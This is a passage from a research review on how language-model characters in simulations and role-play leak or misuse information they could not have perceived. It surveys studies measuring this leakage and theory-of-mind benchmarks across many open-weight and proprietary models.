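When the trained model played separate characters again, its overall goal score was 7.93, up from 6.95, but its score in the mutual-friends task rose only from 5.86 to 6.00. In one conversation, the trained Donovan asked about Chris and then about Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knew. Donovan had learned from the scripts to name a friend straight away, but he didn't know which friend the two shared, as the model writing the scripts had. In the untrained agents' version of the scene, Benjamin listed all five of his friends and they found that Jacob was the one they shared, although Benjamin's instructions told him not to simply list the names.

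Bargaining scores improved far more, from 2.73 to 7.60, but Zhou and colleagues doubt that the model learned to negotiate. Its share of completed sales rose from 30% to 93%, almost exactly the scripts' rate, which is consistent with the model having learned to agree. The clear gain was in style. Replies shrank to about 15 words, and judges no longer significantly preferred the scripts, though the comparison rested on only 30 judgments.

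### Later models and a crowded scale

*Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to repeat part of the comparison on Sotopia's 90 scenarios. A model judge gave the scripts 8.87 for goals and the separate agents 6.54, a wider gap than in the original study. It also scored the scripts lower on keeping secrets, at −2.33 against −1.77 on a scale from −10 to 0. In one script, Kai mentions only "a personal situation" and Chen replies, "Family comes first." Kai had not mentioned family, though Chen could have guessed.

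Twenty-two human raters saw a much smaller difference than the model judge did. On five-point scales, they gave the scripts 3.82 for goals and the agents 3.76, and they rated the scripts slightly better at keeping secrets. Overall, they preferred the scripts by 40.5% to 23.5%, with the remaining votes going to a third system. The human ratings cover only three kinds of scenario, but they suggest that part of the scripts' advantage comes from how the model judge scores them. Shangguan and colleagues had no MINDREADERS condition, so their comparison can't separate the effect of shared knowledge from that of joint authorship.

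In the third system, each agent read only its own side, inferred what its partner probably believed and wanted, and chose among several candidate replies. It scored 7.92 for goals, which closed more than half the gap between the plain agents and the scripts, and it kept secrets better than either. *Social World Models* (2025) found something similar with o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, where a prediction of the social situation helped most pairings of agent and predictor.

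The goal score has become a poor way to tell models apart. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 9.61, Qwen3.8-27B 9.21 and GPT-4o 9.12. The models differed more in how often they reached outcomes that the researchers could verify. Scores from different studies are also not comparable, since GPT-4o scored 6.54 in Shangguan and colleagues' test.

### How current simulations divide information

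Many recent simulators give each character its own view of the conversation, but they differ in what they hide. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) used two copies of Llama 3, each with a hidden goal and personality, to generate test conversations in which characters misread one another. Before every line, the model wrote the character's thoughts in brackets, and a program deleted them before the other copy read the line. One character could then believe that the other was relieved when the other's deleted thoughts expressed frustration. Such mistakes arose without being scripted because each copy saw only the other's spoken words.

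*Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how news spreads among five LLM-based agents. The agents could see one another's profiles, but not their memories or what they thought of one another. The experimenters told all five agents the news at once, told only one, or told one more each round.

Keeping information separate is harder in groups. The original Sotopia sends every character the same observation each turn. This is harmless when there are only two characters, but with a third present, a private remark reaches someone who should not hear it. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds direct messages and has the program assemble a separate observation for each character. Its 160 workplace scenarios have three to five characters. In one, a personnel officer has to help plan layoffs without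 revealing that an employee is on protected leave.

Because the program enforced the boundaries, the agents had to ask for the facts they lacked, and they rarely did. GPT-5, with an added step for reasoning about the others, did best, scoring 0.62 out of 1 on a combined measure of sharing, asking, speed and privacy. Across all the models, in about 80% of the failures to seek a needed fact, the agent never asked anyone. Scripts make asking unnecessary, since Donovan already has Jacob's name.

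Readers of a study can't always tell which arrangement it used. Zhou and colleagues had to search the program code of a well-known simulated town, published in 2023, to find that an early version wrote conversations in a way similar to SCRIPT. They proposed a "simulation card" on which researchers would report, among other things, what each agent can see. The wording of a prompt doesn't reliably show this. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses a Sotopia prompt in which each agent reads that its goal "is only visible to you". The MINDREADERS prompt contains the same sentence, but the other character's goal appears a few lines later.

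### When plausible text is all anyone wants

These problems don't matter for some uses where the dialogue only has to read well. A novelist knows every character's secrets, and a studio that needs background chatter for a tavern scene can accept drinkers who agree too easily. Writing the whole conversation in one pass also takes little compute, and people like the results. But it isn't always the best method. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (2025) found that models followed instructions about a group conversation more consistently when they wrote it turn by turn.

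The reply fails when someone draws a conclusion from how the characters reached the ending. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that developers mostly check whether simulated people converse plausibly, while a scientific simulation needs a faithful decision process. The same concern applies to training data and to tests of AI assistants, where a simulated customer with too much information can inflate the score.

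*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the training problem in counseling by comparing real chats between distressed people and trained supporters with several sets of generated ones. The chats that a model wrote in a single pass look realistic if judged by their endings, since 61% ended with the person in a positive mood, compared with about 67% of the real chats.

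Gong and colleagues then measured how much the counselor's behavior helps predict the patient's next emotional state once the patient's current state is known. This is I(*X*ₜ; *Y*ₜ₊₁ | *Y*ₜ), where *X*ₜ is the counselor's strategy or emotion and *Y*ₜ is the patient's level of distress. A scriptwriter can produce a high value without either character responding to the other, by planning for the counselor to turn encouraging and the patient to cheer up at the same late stage. To correct for this, Gong and colleagues subtracted the value they got after shuffling counselor turns among moments with the same patient state and the same stage of the conversation.

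For the counselor's emotion, the corrected value was 0.019 bits in the real chats and 0.001 bits in conversations that GPT-4o wrote in a single pass. Instructions to make the patient respond to the counselor raised it only to 0.002 bits. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, such instructions closed less than 15% of the gap between generated and real chats. A model trained on the generated conversations could learn when patients tend to recover without learning what helps them.

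Splitting the roles between two agents did not solve this. In Gong and colleagues' own two-agent conversations, the counselor's behavior again only weakly predicted the patient's next state, and only about 20% of the conversations ended positively. In an earlier set of two-agent conversations, 84% ended positively, but the patients were no more responsive. Separate contexts keep the patient from acting on the counselor's plan, but they don't make the patient react to what the counselor says.

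## Do characters use facts they could not have heard, seen or understood?

Many games and simulations keep a record of who is in the room, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. A program passes this record to a model, which writes one character's next line. The record may include the full text of what everyone said, with a note on whether that character could hear or understand it. Keeping what the character missed out of the line then depends on how the model uses the note.

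Zhang's study of role-playing models is the most direct test of this arrangement so far. It uses 480 short scenes to test 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each with at most 40 billion parameters. Zhang also ran the main conditions on a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and on six proprietary models.

### The glove and the broom

One scene takes place in Harrowbay, an invented coastal district where Mira Sen is a volunteer. In the scene data, Alex says, "The glove is in the church." A field beside the sentence is set to "false", meaning that Mira could not hear it. Her companion then asks what information she got about the item and its location. A second version of the scene is identical, except that Alex says the broom is in the stairwell.

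Playing Mira in the first version, Qwen3.5-9B replied, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", and added that Alex hadn't been speaking to her directly. In the second version, Mira claimed to have heard about the broom in the stairwell and made the same excuse. When asked in a separate call, outside the role, whether Mira had heard the remark, the model correctly answered no both times.

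Zhang also ran the scene with the field set to "true", so that Mira could hear Alex. The field should have determined what Mira knew, but changing it hardly affected her replies. She again reported the glove in the church or the broom in the stairwell, which she could now legitimately know about.

To calculate net use, Zhang scores each reply with the formula

D = I(target) − I(foil).

The *target* is the fact in the version the model read, and the *foil* is the fact in the other version. I(target) is 1 if the reply names the target's object or its place, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) works the same way. Net use is the average of D, in percentage points.

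| What Mira does | D, glove version | D, broom version | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hidden fact each time | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 100 |
| Always guesses the church | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Says she heard nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

A character who always guesses "the church" will be right in one version and wrong in the other, so the guesses cancel out. This correction works only for averages. If Mira names the church once, that reply alone doesn't show whether she was guessing.

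A program scores the replies by searching them for 12 objects and 12 places, along with their synonyms. Two people checked samples of the replies without seeing the program's labels. Their judgments of whether a reply used the target matched the program's in 773 of 782 cases.

### Unknown languages and unheard speech

In Study 1, a character from a role-playing game is present while someone says where an object is, and a companion who missed the remark asks about it. The speech is either in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which the character doesn't speak, or in English that the character can't hear. All 11 models could understand the foreign sentences, translating both the object and the place correctly at least 85% of the time in each language.

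Zhang worded the character's limits in five ways. The table shows average net use for each wording, with the reduction from the least explicit one in brackets.

| What the model reads about the character's limits | Net use |
|---|---|
| *Foreign speech* | |
| A list of the languages the character speaks | 66.7 |
| A field stating that the character did not understand | 45.1 (−21.6) |
| The list, plus a sentence stating that the character doesn't speak the language | 34.0 (−32.7) |
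| *Unheard English speech* | |
| A field stating that the character could not hear | 72.2 |
| The field, plus a description of the scene that makes the speech inaudible | 46.4 (−25.8) |

Listing the character's languages barely helped. Leaving out the list changed net use by less than five points in each group of characters Zhang compared. The list can help only if the model infers from the absence of Spanish that the character didn't understand the conversation.

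When asked in separate calls, ten of the 11 models correctly said whether the character understood the speech in 87% to 100% of scenes. Yet in the scenes where they were right, net use was still 68.4 points. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for facts stored in a model's weights. GPT-5.5 recognized 86.9% of the limits on a character's knowledge but declined only 45.2% of the questions beyond those limits.

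Some of the leaks happen because the model misreads what the character heard or understood. In all 288 scenes with foreign speech, GLM-4.7-Flash wrongly answered that the character understood it. When the character hadn't heard the speech, Phi-4 answered correctly in only 34% of scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in only 54%.

Sometimes a character denies understanding other people's speech but still uses what they said. One character complained, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." This happened in about 5% of replies when the prompt stated outright that the character didn't speak the language.

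Net use also depended on the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. So the characters volunteered hidden facts even when nobody asked for them. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the target, so the information came from the speech.

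Larger models leaked more in two families. With only the list of languages, net use rose from 13.9 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 82.7 for the 9-billion-parameter model. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 points for the smallest model to 69.7 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The smallest models may follow less of the foreign speech, in which case their low scores are weak evidence that they keep information apart. The trend reversed for the largest Gemma-4 model, with 31 billion parameters, which scored 45.7 with the list and 3.1 with a field stating that the character did not understand.

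The overall result held when the game characters were replaced and when partial leaks were excluded. With new characters in a present-day setting, net use for foreign speech was 50.1 points. When Zhang counted a reply only if it named both the object and the place, net use was 47.8 points for foreign speech and 54.5 for unheard speech.

Instructing the models to preserve the limits of the character's knowledge roughly halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, to 23 points each, but Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 84.

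### Hidden actions, private messages and choices

A character can miss information for reasons other than language or distance, so Study 2 adds actions the character can't see and private messages sent to someone else. Each scene describes a single event and little else. The table gives net use in 96 scenes with invented characters like Mira, whom no model could have known about beforehand.

| What the character misses | Average of 11 models | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Nemotron-3-Nano | Qwen3.5-9B |
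|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech it can't hear | 74.7 | 5.5 | 87.2 | 99.0 | 97.4 |
| Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 51.3 |
| An action it can't see | 60.6 | 16.4 | 66.4 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| A private message | 72.0 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 99.0 | 96.4 |

A model may leak one kind of hidden information but not another. Mistral-Small-24B's characters almost never used information spoken in a language they didn't understand, but in most replies they repeated speech they couldn't have heard and private messages they hadn't received. Gemma-4-12B's leakage was 79 points for private messages and 24 points for hidden actions. A developer who tested only language barriers could miss most of the leaks.

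How the limits were worded mattered here too. In some versions, the scene data listed everyone who perceived the event, and the model had to notice that the character was not on the list. Compared with the list, a direct yes-or-no field reduced net use by 18 to 33 points, except for private messages, where the difference was 3.4 points. Adding a written rule to the field reduced net use by another 18 to 38 points for unheard speech, hidden actions and private messages, but by only 4 points for foreign speech.

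The leaks did not fade as the conversation went on. Zhang had the four models in the table answer after two or four neutral exchanges. After four, net use ranged from 51 to 71 points, depending on the kind of event. For foreign speech, it had risen from 43 to 58. The event stayed in the context throughout, so the test doesn't show whether characters would keep using a fact after the original text was gone.

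The same models took the search test from the opening section. If characters always followed the hidden fact, the shift would be 100 points. It was 63 points for unheard speech, about 55 each for foreign speech and private messages, and 49 for hidden actions. The order of the two places in the prompt did not explain the shift. In a stealth game, the same error would send a guard who heard nothing straight to the player's hiding place.

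### The proprietary models

The proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only the question about what the speakers had said, which drew the most leaks from the other models. The first four columns of numbers show net use in Study 1's scenes. The last column covers speech that the characters could understand.

| Model | Languages listed | Field: not understood | Languages plus sentence | Field: not heard | Permitted use (%) |
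|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked forbidden information, and they still often used information when it was permitted. Some current models can therefore do the task, even when the forbidden sentence is in the context.

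DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved much more like the smaller open-weight models, which averaged 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech on the same question. It correctly answered every separate question about what the characters could perceive.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception among the proprietary models. It leaked 26.0 points with the list of languages and 35.8 with the field stating that the character did not understand, although that field had reduced leaks in the open-weight models. These runs used the lowest reasoning setting that each provider allowed. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's leakage with the list of languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points, and its permitted use stayed at 100%. Zhang tested high effort only on Sonnet and only with that list, but the large drop suggests that low-effort results can overstate how much a model leaks at higher effort.

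Reasoning did much less for the open-weight models, which had it switched off in the main tests. Across seven of them, switching it on barely changed net use for foreign speech and reduced net use for unheard speech by 8.5 points. Almost all of that reduction came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose net use fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's net use for foreign speech rose from 63 to 89. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", and the character then told the companion where the wallet was.

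### Small changes to the prompt

Gemma-4-31B's leakage of unheard speech fell from 51 points in Study 1 to no more than about 5 in Study 2, and Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 60 to 9. The characters could not hear the speech in either study, so something else in the prompts must have caused the drop.

To find it, Zhang started with the Study 2 prompt and swapped in four parts of the Study 1 prompt: the general instructions, the character sheet, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the companion's question. The table shows net use of unheard speech for five of the models.

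| Model | Study 2 prompt | New instructions | New character sheet | New data layout | New question | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 | not run | 21 |

None of these changes let the character hear more, yet the new data layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points. Qwen3.8-27B was most sensitive to the character sheet, and Falcon-H1-34B to the question. Both effects held on 96 new scenes, where the layout raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 96 points and the character sheet raised Qwen3.8-27B from 6 to 72.

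The changes can also have a combined effect that testing each one separately would miss. Neither the character sheet nor the data layout alone moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero, but all four changes together produced 21 points. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes.

Making Study 1's prompts more like Study 2's was less effective than the reverse. Zhang removed the character sheet and scene description from Study 1's prompts, which lowered net use across four models by 11 points for unheard speech and 21.5 points for foreign speech. After this and two other changes toward the Study 2 format, Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was still 50 points.

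A 2023 experiment had already found that small changes to a prompt could determine whether a character kept a secret. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 played a character called Bob. Alice told Bob a password and instructed him not to reveal it, then a third character, Charlie, asked him to repeat Alice's words exactly. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times and counted how often Bob kept the password secret. Unlike Mira, Bob was supposed to know the secret, so the experiment tested only whether he would disclose it.

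| What happened before Charlie's request | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 100% |
| Charlie asked for the password and Bob refused | 10% | 63% |
| Charlie asked for the time and Bob answered | 80% | 100% |
| Same refusal as in the second row, but with different character names | 73% | 33% |

GPT-4 became less discreet after an explicit refusal, which might have been expected to reinforce the rule. Changing the names to Jane, Mark and Luke then made GPT-4 worse and GPT-3.5-turbo much better, up from 10% to 73%. With a third set of names, GPT-4 scored 53%, close to its original 63%, and GPT-3.5-turbo was back at 10%. Thirty runs leave a wide margin of error, but not wide enough to explain GPT-3.5-turbo's jump. The researchers had no explanation for the effect of the names.

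Those models are long obsolete, and most current proprietary models are far more consistent across prompts. For the others, a good result with one prompt is weak evidence that the next will also work well. A developer who changes the character sheet needs to test the characters again.

### Does fiction explain the leaks?

Zhang suggests that models may have picked up this habit from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice. A model trained on many such stories may therefore continue any scene from the viewpoint of an all-knowing narrator.

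Study 3 varied the model's writing role to check whether characters used facts they could not have known. In one version, the model wrote the character's line as the author of the scene, and in another it described the scene as a narrator.

| Role of the model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Permitted use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| Author writing the character's line | 76 | 81 | 84 |
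| Narrator | 95 | 97 | 98 |

A narrator may report the hidden fact, so the last row only confirms that the models had access to it. Models leaked the fact slightly more when speaking as the character than when writing as the author. They should have leaked it much less if speaking as the character made them adopt that character's point of view. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand reduced leaks in role-play by about 20 points, but it also reduced permitted use by 9 points.

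These results fit the fiction explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the model tends to answer questions with any relevant text in its context. Such a model would leak at similar rates whether it answered as a character or as the author, even if its training data contained no fiction.

Fiction also contains many examples of characters who use only what they could have learned. An author may translate the mechanics' Spanish for the reader, but wouldn't normally have a character who speaks no Spanish repeat what the mechanics said. Many plots depend on a character not knowing something the reader knows. A model that had learned to write dialogue from novels should therefore do well when it writes as the author, but the open-weight models did badly.

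The effects of the prompt's format are mixed evidence. The character sheet that triggered the behavior in Qwen3.8-27B could make a prompt look more like the start of a story. But the effect of the data layout on Gemma-4-31B is hard to explain this way, since neither version of the data looks like prose fiction.

Similar errors occur in tasks without a story. In the Director Task, a person asks the model to move a block on a table, but a screen hides one of the blocks from that person. The model should consider only the blocks that the person can see. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that nine vision-language models identified the blocks visible to the person correctly 71.3% of the time but moved the correct block only 12.0% of the time. In 77.8% of trials, they moved the hidden block.

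Asking first which blocks the person could see raised correct moves to 59.3%. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) describes a later version of the task, in which the same kind of question made models choose the hidden block more often. So even outside fiction, models can state a limit but fail to act on it, and their choices can change with the wording. This makes a broader cause more likely, although moving blocks differs from speaking for a character.

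The proprietary models presumably also learned from large amounts of fiction, yet most of them hardly leak. Later training therefore seems able to override whatever models learn from fiction.

The fiction explanation is plausible but weakly supported. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of fiction and compare their leaks. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes a five-point scale that could be used to rate the training text by how far it presents events through one character's perceptions, thoughts and feelings.

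### Longer stories

Zhang's scenes are a few lines long, come from templates and hide one fact each. An evening-long murder mystery has many secrets, and its designer may not have recorded who knows each one. Other researchers have used longer or more natural stories, but without paired versions to correct for guessing.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, took stories posted online, shortened them to an average of 93 words, and asked models to predict what a character would do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, in a park. Out of Mark's sight, Rufus stops beside an injured person. Mark knows only that Rufus hasn't come back, so the correct prediction is that Mark will go and look for the dog. A model that uses the hidden fact predicts that he will call 911.

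Claude 4.5 Opus was the most accurate model, choosing correctly 69% of the time, and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. Guessing would give 50%, and two people who each answered 50 questions scored 92%. Longer reasoning did not clearly improve accuracy. These models are older than the proprietary ones in Zhang's study, and they predicted a character's action rather than speaking as the character.

Yang and colleagues also made the task harder in a way that matters for real games. They had annotators remove any statement that the character didn't know the hidden fact, so the models had to infer this. Telling the models to pay attention to what the character knows raised accuracy by 14.8 points on average, and the best model then reached 85%. The models therefore failed in large part because they didn't consider the character's knowledge unless told to.

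*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested characters from eight whole novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*. GPT-5-mini answered multiple-choice questions as a character and could also say that the character didn't know. Given only a character profile, it declined 38% of the questions about things the character couldn't know and correctly answered 36% of the questions about things the character could know.

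Tang and colleagues then gave the model three systems that search the whole book for relevant passages. With these, it answered 64% to 66% of the permitted questions correctly but declined only 9% to 11% of the forbidden ones. Any knowledge of *Dracula* the model had from training was the same with and without the search systems, so it does not explain the difference in results. The extra passages helped the model answer questions about a character's own life, but they also supplied facts that the character could not have known.

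The longest interactions are in *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had each of six models continue 40 stories from the middle, playing all the main characters for a median of 18 rounds. Each character had a separate card with its own private knowledge. At the first of five interviews, the researchers asked characters about a fact from another character's card. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 of about 74 characters (8% to 15%) revealed that they knew it.

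These rates are far below those of the open-weight models in the paired scenes, as expected when each character reads mainly its own card. They are also less certain. Another model judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 of 100 verdicts. The judge was told not to count guesses, but without paired versions of the stories, there is no measure of how often a character would guess the fact correctly by chance.

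The cards may have caused some of the leaks. The card for Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter, lists things she does not know, including that a woman named Yola drinks white wine mixed with fruit every morning. Like the *Toy Story* game's note about Buzz Lightyear, this entry puts the secret into the model's context.

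## Does a model know which character knows what?

Most of the open-weight models in Zhang's study could say whether a character had understood a remark, yet their characters often repeated remarks they hadn't understood. Judging what a character has understood takes *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want, including when they are wrong. The best models now do well on several of the many tests of this ability.

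### From Sally and Anne to conversations

In the classic false-belief test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. Birch and Bloom's violin story is a harder version for adults.

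The test works only because Sally is wrong about where the marble is. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could give the right answer without thinking about Sally. A good test must also rule out simpler ways to reach the right answer, such as matching words or remembering the story.

Language models may remember the answers to these stories, since their training text describes Sally and Anne many times. GPT-3 passed the standard stories but failed when a researcher made changes that would not confuse a person. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles, because newer models might have seen the published ones. Models trained to reason before answering handled the changes better. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that the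 models have a new way of reasoning about minds.

Written stories can also give the answer away by stating that someone "did not see this". Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, therefore used 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. In one of them, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers six types of question:

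- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers in its own words.
- The same question, with a choice between "golden retriever" and "she doesn't know".
- Who knows the correct answer to the question "What breed is Linda's dog?" The model lists the names.
- Does David know the correct answer to that question? The model says yes or no for each person.
- Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? The model lists the names.
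- Linda has a golden retriever. Does Sally know this? The model says yes or no for each person.

All six questions depend on who was present when Linda described the dog. A model that has worked this out should answer them all correctly, but one that gets only some right may be relying on the format of the question. Kim and colleagues call such partial success "illusory" theory of mind. Their strictest scores give credit only when every answer about the same piece of information is right. They also wrote the wrong answers to share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so word matching leads to mistakes.

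The models' original scores were low. In a comparison that left out the free-response question, graduate students answered every question correctly in 87.5% of 32 question sets. GPT-4, when told to think step by step, scored 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% in October 2023. A smaller model trained on other conversations from the test scored 53.7%.

When models listed who knew something, they included people who had been absent more often than they left out people who had been present. Step-by-step reasoning made them include fewer people who didn't know, but it also made most models leave out more people who did. A character that followed a list made this way would leak less, but it would also use fewer of the facts it was allowed to know.

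### Newer scores and harder conversations

In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 324 belief questions from FANToM and had them reason step by step. GPT-5.4 answered 88% correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 83%, Qwen3.5-27B 81% and Gemma-4-26B 69%. In 2023, GPT-4 answered about two-thirds of such questions correctly.

These scores count each question separately, so they can't be compared with the 26.6%. If errors were independent, a model that answered 88% of single questions correctly would get all five questions in a set right only 53% of the time. Errors about the same conversation probably occur together, so the true figure would be higher.

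Lei and colleagues also tried a method that works out each character's perspective before answering. Even then, models sometimes assumed that someone who arrived for the end of a conversation had heard all of it. In a story, a model making this mistake could treat a cook who walks in on the last words of a quarrel as having heard the whole quarrel.

Other recent results are harder to interpret. In *Jev-ToM* (2026), Chung, Chan and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from nine tests by returning an option label. On the questions they selected from FANToM, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 72% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 62%, while a GPT-3.5 model from 2023 scored 78%. Newer models may be no better at this task, or the set-up may have put them at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on *CoMMET* (2026), which uses open-ended questions about several kinds of mental state. For 93% of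 the stories, the model answered every question correctly.

*DIAMONDS* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) added arithmetic to the conversations. In one, a group is planning a science fair. Alex asks for 15 handouts at $2 each, then raises the number to 20 while Chen is out of the room. Chen should therefore think the handouts will cost $30, although they will cost $40. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models from 2024.

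| Model | Question about the facts | Question about a participant who heard every relevant update | Question about a participant who missed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 78.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 54.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.2 | 51.6 | 21.7 |

Someone who heard every relevant update should arrive at the true total, so the first two columns require the same calculations. Claude scored almost the same in both, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain its 50-point drop in the last column. GPT-4o lost 19 points merely from being asked for a participant's view. A model that used the hidden update would give the true total in the last column, but the scores don't show whether the wrong answers there were true totals or other numbers. About 9% of the test items may also be faulty, judging by a sample that Ghosh and colleagues had experts check.

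### Knowing what Mary knows and predicting what she does

FANToM and DIAMONDs ask what someone knows or believes. A model that plays a character also has to turn that knowledge into behavior. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested the two separately. In one of their two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

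1. *Mental state*: Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
2. *Behavior*: Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (She will pay.)
3. *Judgment*: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The 1,147 stories cover ten kinds of hidden information, including flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three trained annotators all judged valid. The stories avoid words such as "notice", so the model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can.

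The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All six models almost always recognized what the character didn't know. But GPT-5 scored 34 points lower when predicting what the character would do, and 59 points lower when judging the character's behavior, than when identifying what the character knew. People who answered 150 of the questions were much more consistent across these three types of question.

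Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, as if Mary had known about the mold. But a model that tends to call any action unreasonable would also score badly, because "reasonable" is always the right answer. The test doesn't include matching stories without the hidden problem, which could measure that tendency. Three leading models stayed below 30% with every wording of the question that Gu and colleagues tried.

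The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence that they use the hidden fact. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control. Its step-by-step reasoning started from the fact that there was a snake and concluded that "the neighbor's primary concern would likely be safety". The reasoning did not mention that the neighbor couldn't see into the toolbox.

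### Prompts that narrow the gap

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to use what they knew about a character. In one, they added the mental-state question and the model's own answer to the prompt as a reminder. They also had models reason step by step, either with no further guidance or with an instruction to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

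| Question and model | No help | Reminder | Step by step | Step by step about awareness | Awareness and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Behavior* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 62.8 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 77.2 | 92.7 | 96.9 |
| *Judgment* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 25.8 | 35.2 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
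| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.9 | 84.1 | 39.4 | 77.8 | 96.5 |

The reminder contains only what the model had already worked out, yet it raised Claude's judgment score by 59 points. A general tendency to criticize would not explain that increase. The models evidently had the information they needed but often failed to use it unless the prompt included it.

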